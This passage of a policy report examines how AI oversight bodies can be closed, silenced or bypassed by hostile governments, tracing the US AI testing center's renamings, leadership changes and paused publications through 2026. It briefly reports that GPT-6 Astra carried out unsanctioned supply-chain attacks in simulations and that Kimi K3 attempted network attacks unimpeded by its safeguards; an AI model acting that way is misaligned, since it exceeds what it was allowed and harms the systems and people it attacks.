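# How to design AI oversight bodies that survive hostile political leadership

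## What an AI oversight body does, and how a government can disable one

An AI oversight body tests, investigates, advises on or regulates AI systems or the government's own use of them. Some are small offices founded in the last few years, and others are older watchdogs and safety boards whose work now includes AI. Most are part of the executive branch, which a president or prime minister runs, so one election can change the people above them. A hostile executive is a president, minister or government, of any party, that wants to close, silence or co-opt an oversight body. How a body fares under one depends heavily on arrangements that few people notice while relations are good, such as who signed its founding document and who can dismiss its director.

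### Five kinds of body

A testing institute runs experiments on AI models and reports what it finds, but relies on others to act on the findings. The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organization within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It tests leading models before and after release, including for how much they could help in a cyberattack. In September 2026 it published a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

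A regulator can compel companies to act. The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and since August 2, 2026 it has had enforcement powers over the companies that provide the most advanced models. It can demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, or have a model withdrawn from the market, though the Commission says its first choice is technical dialogue with companies. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The office needs enough staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for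 supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

An advisory board gives opinions but cannot order anyone to follow them. The US example is the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that advises the president. The US Code requires the Secretary of Commerce to establish the committee and lets the secretary choose its members.

The internal watchdog in most large US departments is an inspector general, who audits and investigates the department and reports to both its head and Congress. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), from the inspector general's office at the Department of Veterans Affairs, examined two general-purpose chat tools that clinicians used to draft notes and summarize care. The department had classed a specialized AI note-taking tool as high-impact, which means it must be tested before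 use, but had not done the same for the chat tools, although clinicians used them for similar work. The department also had no way to trace which records AI had written. It accepted two of the inspector general's three recommendations outright and the third in principle.

An accident investigator works back from a failure to its cause. On January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children and prompted a remote human helper in Michigan to say whether the bus had its signals on. The helper wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This preliminary account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The board is still seeking the probable cause and intends to issue safety recommendations. A road-safety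 regulator had opened its own evaluation of similar incidents in October 2025, and in December Waymo had notified it of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. A separate inquiry into causes can bring out details that a software update can miss, such as the helper's wrong answer.

### How a US agency comes into being and runs

In the United States, Congress creates agencies by statute. *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies* (Garvey and Stiff, 2023) describes this power as broad, covering an agency's structure and operations and, within constitutional limits, the rules for appointing and removing its officials. The president can also create a body by executive order, a signed directive to the executive branch, and a department head can create one by internal decision. *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (Congressional Research Service, 2025)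 traces the department heads' power to a so-called housekeeping statute, which lets them regulate how their departments distribute and perform their business. A federal appeals court accepted that the Secretary of Labor could create a review board, choose its members and let it make final decisions in whistleblower appeals, although no statute mentioned the board.

An AI oversight body may be statutory, meaning that a law requires it to exist, or discretionary, meaning that an official created it and may close it. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, described ten federal groups that oversee or advise on the government's AI work, and it named a statute as the founding act of only four. The others include a council that dates from a 1993 executive order and a committee that the White House set up in 2018. A president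 can undo a predecessor's orders. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded President Biden's October 2023 AI order, which had placed more than 100 requirements on federal agencies.

The president nominates candidates for the top posts, and the Senate votes on whether to confirm them. Congress may let a department head or a court appoint inferior officers, meaning those supervised by another officer below the president. When a Senate-confirmed post becomes vacant, an acting official can often fill it temporarily without a Senate vote.

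Many appointees serve under at-will removal, so their superior can dismiss them for any reason or none. Others have for-cause protection, meaning the law allows their dismissal only for stated faults. *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)* (Datla and Revesz, 2013) traces the traditional wording, "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", to an act of 1887. The Supreme Court case Trump v. Slaughter concerned how far Congress may still grant such protection.

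Congress funds agencies through appropriations laws, which most agencies need renewed each year. The White House budget office then releases the money to agencies through a process called apportionment. According to the Congressional Research Service, if Congress has appropriated money to one body for a particular task, the executive generally may not transfer it to another body for that task without new authority from Congress. If appropriations lapse, much of the government shuts down. VA OIG began its review of chat tools on October 14, 2025, and six days later had to suspend it for more than three weeks because of a shutdown.

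### Three senses of survival

An oversight body can survive a change of government in three senses. It may still exist, with a legal basis, a name and a budget line; it may still do its work; and it may still be able to say things that the political leaders above it dislike.

A body can survive in one of these senses and not in another. The US Commerce Department's testing center for AI models was first called the AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 CAISSI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story run by ABC News, reported that in November 2026 the center still had its allocation of $10 million a year but had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. It had survived in the first sense but, as far as the public could see, not in the third. The second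 is hard to judge from outside, since published results are the usual evidence that a testing body is testing.

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee may be another case. Its statute is still in force and requires it to report to the president and Congress at least every three years, according to a copy of the text at PolicyRisk. But NIST's web page for the committee, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, listed no scheduled meetings when NIST updated it in July 2026. This is weak evidence of anything worse than a pause, since boards can be inactive between meetings.

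An agency's work can also continue through a reorganization. In 2003 the Secretary of Homeland Security moved the Federal Air Marshal Service from the Transportation Security Administration to the immigration enforcement agency, and in 2005 moved it back, but there were air marshals throughout. A new name or place on the organization chart is a reason to look closer, but by itself it is weak evidence that an oversight body has been disabled.

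### Seven methods

A government that wants an oversight body out of the way can choose among seven methods, alone or together.

1. Abolish it. Ending a statutory body takes an act of Congress; ending a discretionary one takes an order or a letter from the official who created it, or from a successor.
2. Dismiss its leaders. The president or department head gives notice and installs someone more agreeable, and where for-cause protection applies must also name a fault that the law recognizes.
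3. Leave posts vacant. A board without a quorum, the least number of members it needs in office before it can act, cannot decide anything, and to bring this about a president need only nominate nobody as terms run out.
4. Withhold money. A lasting cut needs a vote in Congress, but a delay, lawful or not, needs only a budget office that holds back the apportionment.
5. Stop publication. The body goes on working but the public no longer sees the results, and an instruction from a superior is enough unless a statute requires the body to publish.
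6. Deny it information or staff. Other offices refuse documents and interviews, or the department dismisses, reassigns or declines to hire the people who do the work.
7. Bypass it or move its work elsewhere. Officials take their questions to another office; a formal transfer needs an act of Congress if the statute gives the task to the body by name, and only a new delegation if it gives the task to the department head or the president.

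The law is clearest on whether a president can abolish an agency that Congress created. In 1973 President Nixon requested no further money for one such agency, the Office of Economic Opportunity, and its head told grant recipients to start winding down, although Congress had required the programs to run until June 1975. A federal court stopped the closure and held that the agency's head had no authority to end either the programs or the agency. The Congressional Research Service calls the case law on this point limited, but the existing cases favor Congress.

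Discretionary bodies lack this protection. On February 25, 2025, six days after an executive order on shrinking the bureaucracy, members of an advisory committee at the General Services Administration, the government's property and purchasing agency, received an email explaining why their committee had been terminated. The Fulcrum, which reported this, adds that under federal law such committees end after two years unless they are renewed. A government can therefore abolish one by failing to renew it. Presidents renew some through periodic orders, such as the White House's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), and a committee left off the list can expire without a formal dismissal.

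Most of the remaining methods do not abolish the body, and several require only a conversation. In June 2026 Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. Staff cuts can be nearly as quick. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the administration was targeting the same unit in its mass firing of probationary employees, who are mainly recent hires. Whatever their purpose, cuts to recent hires affect new offices most, because a larger share of their staff is new.

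Withholding information from an oversight body is even easier. While GAO was preparing its survey of federal AI rules, officials at the White House budget and science offices, which write or coordinate many of those rules, declined to meet its auditors. The science office sent written comments, but the budget office did not respond to the draft.

A government can bypass an oversight body without intending harm. In its November 2026 statement to the Associated Press, the White House said that President Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Presidents are free to consult whom they like, but Congress had founded a different committee to advise the president on AI, the one with nothing on its calendar in July. The president could send the question elsewhere without repealing any of that committee's statute.

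### The price of insulation

Most safeguards against these methods are just as effective against a government with good reasons for using them. A statute can forbid an act, such as dismissing a board member without cause, but it is much harder to write one that blocks vindictive dismissals while allowing overdue ones. For example, if voters elect a government that promised stricter testing of AI models, for-cause protection prevents it from replacing safety board members who side with the developers and have four years left to serve.

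A similar worry has changed American opinion once before. According to Datla and Revesz, reformers in the early twentieth century insulated regulatory commissions to bring expertise into government, and independence from the president became the stated purpose only during the New Deal. By the 1960s it was clear that the commissions suffered from poor decisions and from capture, in which an industry steers its own regulator, much as ordinary executive agencies did. Reformers then proposed more presidential influence to fix these problems. The control that the president loses also does not simply pass to Congress. Feinstein (2019) found that independent agencies appear more independent of Congress as well, contrary to the usual view that they follow its preferences.

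The case for independence, despite its drawbacks, rests partly on trust over time. In *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, Jamison (2026) argues that a company that has made an investment it cannot reverse is exposed to any government that later changes the rules, and that a regulator at some distance from politics makes the government's original promise believable. The same reasoning plausibly applies to an AI developer deciding how much to show a government tester. Distance can also have disadvantages. Some people told the Associated Press that bringing the testing center closer to the president might give it more prominence and perhaps more money.

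 The critics of that move, as ABC News reported, fear that findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry.

Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* recommends writing AI policy on the assumption that one's allies will lose power, and spreading authority beyond the executive. It concedes that spreading authority can also slow a later administration that is trying to put good policy in place quickly, but still favors doing so while the technology is young. That preference depends on a guess that a bad government acting freely would do more harm than a good one acting late. Delay could also do serious harm, because the technology changes from month to month.

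An agency can be independent in some respects and not in others. Datla and Revesz surveyed federal agencies for seven marks of independence, including fixed terms, party balance, and the power to go to court or to Congress without White House approval. They found no single feature that every so-called independent agency shares, and several of the features appeared in agencies that everyone regards as executive. A legislature could therefore protect a testing body's right to publish its results and leave its priorities to elected leaders. Datla and Revesz also argue that courts should not infer one protection from another, so a fixed term, for example, would not imply protection against removal without cause. On that view, a president may do whatever the Constitution allows and the statute does not forbid, so a drafter worried about seven methods of disabling an agency has to address each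 one in the statute.

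## What happened to the US government's AI testing center, 2023 to 2026

The US testing center has never had its own statute. The Commerce Department created it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Without a statute, later officials could rename it, change its tasks and replace its head through ordinary internal decisions, and they did all three in 2025 and 2026.

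### Founding inside NIST

The department placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards and does not regulate companies. Institute staff could test an unreleased model only if its developer agreed. The Associated Press reported that under Biden, the leading developers agreed to share details of their models and follow the administration's testing guidelines. According to NIST, the institute's early work included draft guidance for developers on reducing the risks of their models, a joint test with the UK institute, and an international network of similar bodies.

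The center's main asset was its staff. Transformer's July 2026 analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, credits the center with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led research at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions. But no law required federal officials or AI companies to act on the staff's findings.

President Trump rescinded Biden's AI order in January 2025, but the institute stayed open. News of its joint research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, came out the following month, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

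### A new name and mission in 2025

The institute had no part in an AI summit in Paris early in 2025. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the institute was to be renamed, and that an early draft of the announcement kept its responsibilities largely the same. The name Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), left out the word "safety". The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science".

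Lutnick still wanted models tested. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes his remarks at an awards ceremony in late May, where he said companies want a place to learn whether a model is safe and added that "we're not going to regulate it". The new task list kept the voluntary agreements with developers and focused on what it called demonstrable risks, such as models helping with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Staff were also to look for backdoors and hidden foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems, and to oppose foreign rules that would burden American companies.

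MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described this as the old core mission under a new name, with support from both parties. That description stayed fairly accurate for about a year. The center published evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026, and it agreed with the General Services Administration to help evaluate AI systems that federal agencies might buy. A new government is entitled to change what a testing office works on, and until spring 2026 the change looked more like a redirection than an attack.

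### Burns, Fall and an acting director

In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the center. Burns was gone within days, and accounts of the reason differ. Commerce told Mitchell that it had decided not to go ahead with Burns before the hiring process was complete. Transformer reported that the White House stepped in to remove Burns four days into the job, and that people attributed this partly to its dislike of Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Secretary of War had declared the company a supply chain risk. Neither account mentions any fault in Burns's work.

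Which version is right matters little to someone designing an oversight body, because no law gave the director a fixed term or listed grounds for dismissal. Neither Commerce nor the White House needed a reason to remove the director.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months in the job. A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always intended the appointment to be temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). The department's April statement, as Mitchell quoted it, called Fall the center's "next Director" and mentioned no time limit.

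Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became the center's acting director as well. NIST (2026) had announced his Senate confirmation to the NIST post two weeks earlier. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent head of the center within weeks, but the Associated Press found in November that the center still didn't have one. As a Senate-confirmed official, Raman probably carries more weight in Washington than a newly hired center director would. But he also has to run the rest of NIST, and nobody whose only job is AI testing now speaks for the center.

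### Executive Order 14409 and the halt to publication

On June 2, 2026, while Fall was still director, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security. The order sets up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Developers can then choose to give the government early access, and the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing. Gizmodo reported that early access would come up to 30 days before a model's wider release, down from a reported 90 days in an earlier draft.

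The order put the Treasury Secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency in charge of the classified tests. None of them works for the Commerce Department. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

A week after the signing, the Journal reported that officials, including Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. The center was expected to continue testing internally. The Journal linked the instruction to fears that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Asked for comment, a White House spokeswoman said numerous agencies were contributing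 to the president's AI agenda, but she did not explain the pause.

A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help attackers, and a government may not want rivals to know what it can measure. These are serious reasons to withhold particular details, but much weaker reasons to withhold every report.

Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, took roughly that position in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Budd supported the NSA's role in testing and asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued mainly from competition with China, saying that open findings help American researchers and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He also pointed out that the order lets the NSA director decide when to share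 the classified assessments with developers and researchers, so they might get less information from both CAISI and the NSA.

In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, objected in a letter to Lutnick that, according to press reports, the center's latest evaluations no longer covered whether Chinese models follow the party's talking points (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Trump's own AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study this and publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the blocked reports and the changes of director. Khanna also asked about Commerce's removal in May of a section of its website describing the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In one question Khanna overstated the case by describing Fall as ousted by the White House,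 having written earlier in the same letter that Fall resigned.

Khanna asked for answers by September 1, but a department is not required to answer a letter from a single member of Congress. In November, the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

### What the center still published

On July 17, more than five weeks after the Journal's report, the center released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese model that anyone can download. The Associated Press was therefore too sweeping when it wrote in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. CAISI judged the model probably the most capable of its kind at its release, and about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. It also found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US models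 used for comparison.

Six days later, CAISI and the UK institute released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 a week earlier. The two institutes first asked the model to build working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, whereas the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes then tested it in a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest US models, but it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

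Both reports deal with cyberattacks, where the security case for withholding results is strongest, so security alone does not explain what the center could publish. Both also concern Chinese models, so the halt may have applied mainly to American ones, or officials may have made exceptions. The findings were unlikely to annoy anyone in the administration, because they warned about Chinese products and showed American models ahead. The reports are good evidence that the center could still do its work, but not that it could still publish findings its leaders would dislike.

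NIST's list of AI news shows no model assessment after the one of Kimi K3, which the institutes updated on August 12, but it does include guidance on methods. The center published practices for responding to incidents during the training and testing of AI systems. It was still starting public work more than two weeks after the Associated Press story. On November 24 it released a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for public comment until February 22, 2027. "Uplift" means how much a model helps a person beyond what that person already knows.

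While the center's own model reports were on hold, some findings still reached the public through a company, Scale AI. On October 28 Scale released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. It was the first test to come out of Scale's agreement with the center, and the government chose the subject. Scale ran about 30 leading models on it and told FedScoop that they typically answered about half the questions correctly, and that they usually answered even when they recognized a possible harmful use. But Scale sells testing to governments and hopes to build more such tests for this one, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the administration.

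### Closer to the White House

The center was renamed a second time in autumn 2026 because Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its mission, as given on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, is still essentially the one from 2025 with the new term substituted. That mission still includes leading "unclassified evaluations" of risky capabilities, which leaves the classified ones to others.

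A change in who directs the staff mattered more. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, October 12, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two to help manage the center, which would help explain why Cairncross was giving it instructions in June. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions.

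By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal arrangement is hard for Congress or the courts to examine because there may be no written order to review. It also leaves the center formally inside the Commerce Department.

Trump had meanwhile announced a Super Intelligence Force after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The force is meant to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, became the administration's AI czar, with a similar coordinating role. The center now has to work out its role alongside several powerful offices.

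Supporters of the move hope it will bring the center more prominence and money, and the center would benefit from both. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer puts the 2026 budget at $15 million because it includes half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that the center needs at least $84 million a year for the tasks the AI Action Plan gave it.

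There is also evidence for the argument about prominence, since a testing body far from the center of power can be independent but ignored. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, the center had apparently tested the model concerned only days before it went offline. Yet Transformer found that the outcome depended on a struggle among people the president listened to, including the White House chief of staff and the Treasury Secretary, and that the center's evaluations seemed to have little influence.

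The UK's AI Security Institute still publishes findings about leading American models even though its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so closeness to a head of government does not have to stop a testing body from publishing. Critics of the US arrangement worry about its particular form, with some reason, because Cairncross, one of the two officials named in the plan, had helped to stop the reports. Cairncross's office has also been guarded about its own work. The White House completed the voluntary testing framework in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). In November, Cairncross's office declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing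 Framework*.

### Which methods the government used

The table compares the center's history with the seven methods of disabling an oversight body. It lists what happened to the center regardless of motive, because a long vacancy, for example, can result from hostility or from a slow search for candidates.

| Method | Used on the center? | Legal protection in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish it | No | None. Commerce created the center and could close it. |
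| Dismiss its leaders | Yes. Burns lasted four days, though Commerce describes a change of plan during hiring. Fall resigned. | None. The director had no fixed term or for-cause protection. |
| Leave posts vacant | Yes. The center had no permanent director from July to at least November 2026. | None. No law sets a deadline for filling the post. |
| Withhold money | No report of it. The budget is small, but the center still has its allocation. | Some. Spending law limits what the executive can do with money that Congress has voted. |
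| Stop publication | In part. Reports on two Chinese models and guidance on methods still came out. | None. No statute requires the center to publish. |
| Deny it information or staff | In part. The 2025 firings targeted recent hires, and the White House planned to take three senior officials. | Little. General employment rules protect recent hires least, and developers share their models voluntarily. |
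| Bypass it or move its work | Yes. Other officials decided on Mythos and Fable, and Executive Order 14409 gave the classified tests to other agencies. | None. No statute reserves any task for the center. |

The center's survival is surprising, since abolishing it would have been legally easy. The most likely explanation is that it had useful supporters. OpenAI called for the government to strengthen it, Budd valued its reports on Chinese models, and the administration had assigned it tasks. Bills in Congress would write the center into law, but until one passes, it depends on this support, which is strongest for the work its supporters want.

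## Creation by statute or by executive decision

A statute would take the decision to close the testing center away from the Commerce Department. Federal advisory boards offer the best evidence of how much this would protect the center. When President Trump returned to office in 2025, there were about 1,000 of these boards, more than half of them created by Congress, and his administration soon began closing boards across the government. Their members work part-time on small budgets, so they probably have fewer defenders than a testing center does. But comparing the boards Congress created with the others is fairer than most comparisons, because one administration dealt with both in the same months.

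### Who may close a board

Most of these boards come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. According to the Department of Commerce's *Federal Advisory Committees*, the act is meant to ensure that the public knows about, and can take part in, meetings between agencies and the outside groups that advise them. The act also sets the boards' default life at two years. Who can renew a board or close it early depends on who created it.

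If a president founded it, only a president can renew it or end it early. The department that hosts the board cannot close it.

If a department head created the oversight body, that person or a successor can renew it, or close it early by deciding that it has served its purpose. The decision requires no hearing or vote.

A board that Congress requires lasts as long as its statute provides, and closing it sooner takes another act of Congress. The department still has to file a new charter for it every two years. If the statute sets no duration, however, the board can expire by default after two years, and if the statute only permits an official to create a board, that official can usually close it.

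### The Homeland Security boards

On January 20, 2025, the day Trump took office, Acting Homeland Security Secretary Benjamine Huffman signed a memo dismissing every member of the department's advisory committees, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. He left the committees in place and told the dismissed members that they could reapply.

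The Cyber Safety Review Board lost its members this way while it was investigating Salt Typhoon, a campaign in which hackers linked to China had entered the networks of at least nine telecommunications companies. The department had set up the board under a 2021 executive order to investigate serious computer break-ins. One dismissed member said the review was still at an early stage, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*. Katie Moussouris, a former member, expected any replacements to have to start from scratch because the interview notes would not give them the full context.

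Huffman said the reason was to end "the misuse of resources" and put national security first. A spokesperson told The Record that the department would no longer tolerate committees that "push agendas" undermining its mission or the president's. Neither cited a fault in the Salt Typhoon inquiry.

Mark Green, the Republican who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, argued more convincingly that the new leaders should be free to replace members the Biden administration had chosen, or to decide whether a board was the best way to examine break-ins at all. That is persuasive for a panel that advises on policy, since advice is of little use to a secretary who distrusts the advisers, but less so for an investigation already under way. The election did not change how the hackers got in, and the department could have replaced the members once they had reported.

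Two days after the memo, Kemba Walden, a former acting National Cyber Director, repeated to Green's committee a Biden administration proposal to write the board into law and make it independent of the department. Independence would have been the more useful change. Huffman's memo did not abolish the board, so a statute that only required it to exist would not have stopped him.

The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board lost its members through the same memo. The department had founded it in 2024 to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The board existed without members for the next seven weeks. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* records that on March 12, 2025, the department announced it would terminate the board and seven other bodies, citing Executive Order 14217. In that order, signed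 three weeks earlier, Trump had directed senior officials to identify "unnecessary" advisory committees.

Other boards stayed in that condition. By autumn 2025 the department had formally closed three panels and left about a dozen without members, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*. The March notice listed more closures, perhaps because the count relies on a government database that may omit boards the Homeland Security secretary exempts from the Advisory Committee Act. The department also refilled one panel, the Homeland Security Advisory Council. It reappointed the investor Marc Andreessen, whom it had removed in January, and added new members including Rudy Giuliani, the former New York mayor and Trump ally.

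### How many boards closed, and which kind

Bloomberg Law counted about 160 boards that closed in the fiscal year ending September 30, 2025, roughly 15 percent of the total. Since 1997, an average of 39 boards had closed and 47 had been created each year. The Trump administration had created six new boards.

Congress had created more than 580 of the roughly 1,000 boards, and agencies could not close many of these on their own. The other 420 or so were discretionary, meaning they rested on an executive decision. The published count does not divide the closures between the two kinds, but if nearly all of the 160 closures were of discretionary boards, 38 percent of those boards closed in a single year. The 15 percent figure implies a total nearer 1,070, which lowers the share to 33 percent. A reasonable estimate is that a little over a third of discretionary boards closed and very few statutory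 ones did.

This estimate assumes that closures of statutory boards were rare. The assumption would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion, because the two groups would have closed at the same rate only if Congress had created about 90 of the 160 boards that closed.

The General Services Administration's committee database should settle the question, since it records the legal authority for each board. However, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that tracks the closures, found in July 2026 that the database had not updated its data on terminated committees beyond 2024. The Department of Commerce's own list allows a partial check. Commerce ended fourteen boards in February 2025, all of them discretionary, because it had determined that their purposes "have been fulfilled". Four more expired in September when Trump did not renew them, three of them presidential boards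 and one discretionary. None of these 18 was a board that Congress required. (The list marks two others as lapsed without giving their legal basis.)

The administration generally justified the closures by calling the boards wasteful. The February order was intended to "minimize Government waste and abuse", and a White House spokesperson later described a "glut of redundant, taxpayer-funded advisory committees", according to *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, a Nature analysis reprinted in Scientific American. The argument had some merit. Carrie Wolinetz, who used to run several such panels at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), told Nature that some committees do become obsolete and that agencies should review them regularly. The Energy Department replaced six specialist science panels with a single broader one.

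The individual closures are harder to defend on those grounds. Almost a third went against the recommendation of the agency that ran the board. The Agriculture Department first told a member of its fruit and vegetable committee that it was closing every committee the law did not require, and later that the reason was money. The committee had cost $81,000 the previous year, mostly for travel, and the member said the committee was willing to meet by video. The first explanation fits the estimate above rather well, because it amounts to choosing which boards to close by who founded them.

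### What the Advisory Committee Act protects

The act did little to keep boards from being shut down, but it has partly constrained what replaces them. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine advisory committee and appointed new ones. The following March a federal judge temporarily blocked the new appointments, ruling that they probably violated the legal requirement for a fair balance of expertise and viewpoints. The department then revised the committee's charter, broadening its scope and focusing it on vaccine risks. The Energy Secretary had picked five researchers skeptical of mainstream climate science to write a report, without announcing the group or opening its meetings. Two advocacy groups sued, and they won in January 2026.

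A government can avoid these rules by taking advice in a form the act does not cover. NIH dissolved more than two dozen boards that reviewed grant applications and moved much of their work to temporary panels, which do not have to meet the act's standards for openness and balance, according to Bloomberg Law.

The same rules could hinder a later president who wants the old boards back. Glen Staszewski, a professor of administrative law, told Bloomberg Law that rebuilding the system would take "lots of time and effort", because the act sets a demanding process for creating a board. Closing a board takes only a single decision, so a discretionary body is vulnerable at each change of government, and the damage done by a hostile executive can last well into the term of a supportive successor.

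### Older studies of how long agencies last

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) is the usual source for the idea that government agencies rarely die. Kaufman listed 175 organizations that existed within the federal executive in 1923 and found that 148 of them, about 85 percent, still existed in 1973. That is a loss of roughly one in 300 organizations a year.

Comparing the agencies that exist on two dates misses any that were founded and closed in between. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis instead followed US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 from their founding, and found that 62 percent had ended. Using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study what affects how long patients live, he found that political turnover was one of the main causes, because an agency was in more danger once its founders' opponents came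 to power.

In *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), Daniel Carpenter and Lewis added a theory of when agencies are closed. Politicians learn slowly whether an agency is worth its cost, because informative failures are rare. The model therefore predicts that the risk of closure starts low, rises over the early years as evidence comes in, and then declines for agencies that last.

Lewis's finding about political turnover has held up well. The AI Safety and Security Board was created under Biden and lost its members on the first day of the next administration. In at least some cases, age gave less protection than the 2004 model would suggest. The State Department's council on overseas schools closed in March 2025 after 58 years, although the department wanted to keep it. The historical averages were also a poor guide to the pace, since boards closed about four times as fast as in a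 typical year. But none of the three studies was mainly about advisory boards, which are easier to close than a bureau with staff and a building. The studies are more useful for identifying which bodies are at risk than for forecasting how many will close.

The testing center turned three in November 2026. Under the 2004 model, the risk to an agency is still rising at that age. The center has already been through one change in the party in power.

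### Boards that exist only in law

Congress created the National Science Board in 1950 to oversee the National Science Foundation, which funds nearly $9 billion of basic research a year. On Friday, April 24, 2026, the White House dismissed every board member, 22 in all according to Nature. Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (2026) reports that the foundation then had no board, director or deputy director, and that the White House gave no reason for the dismissals until Monday afternoon.

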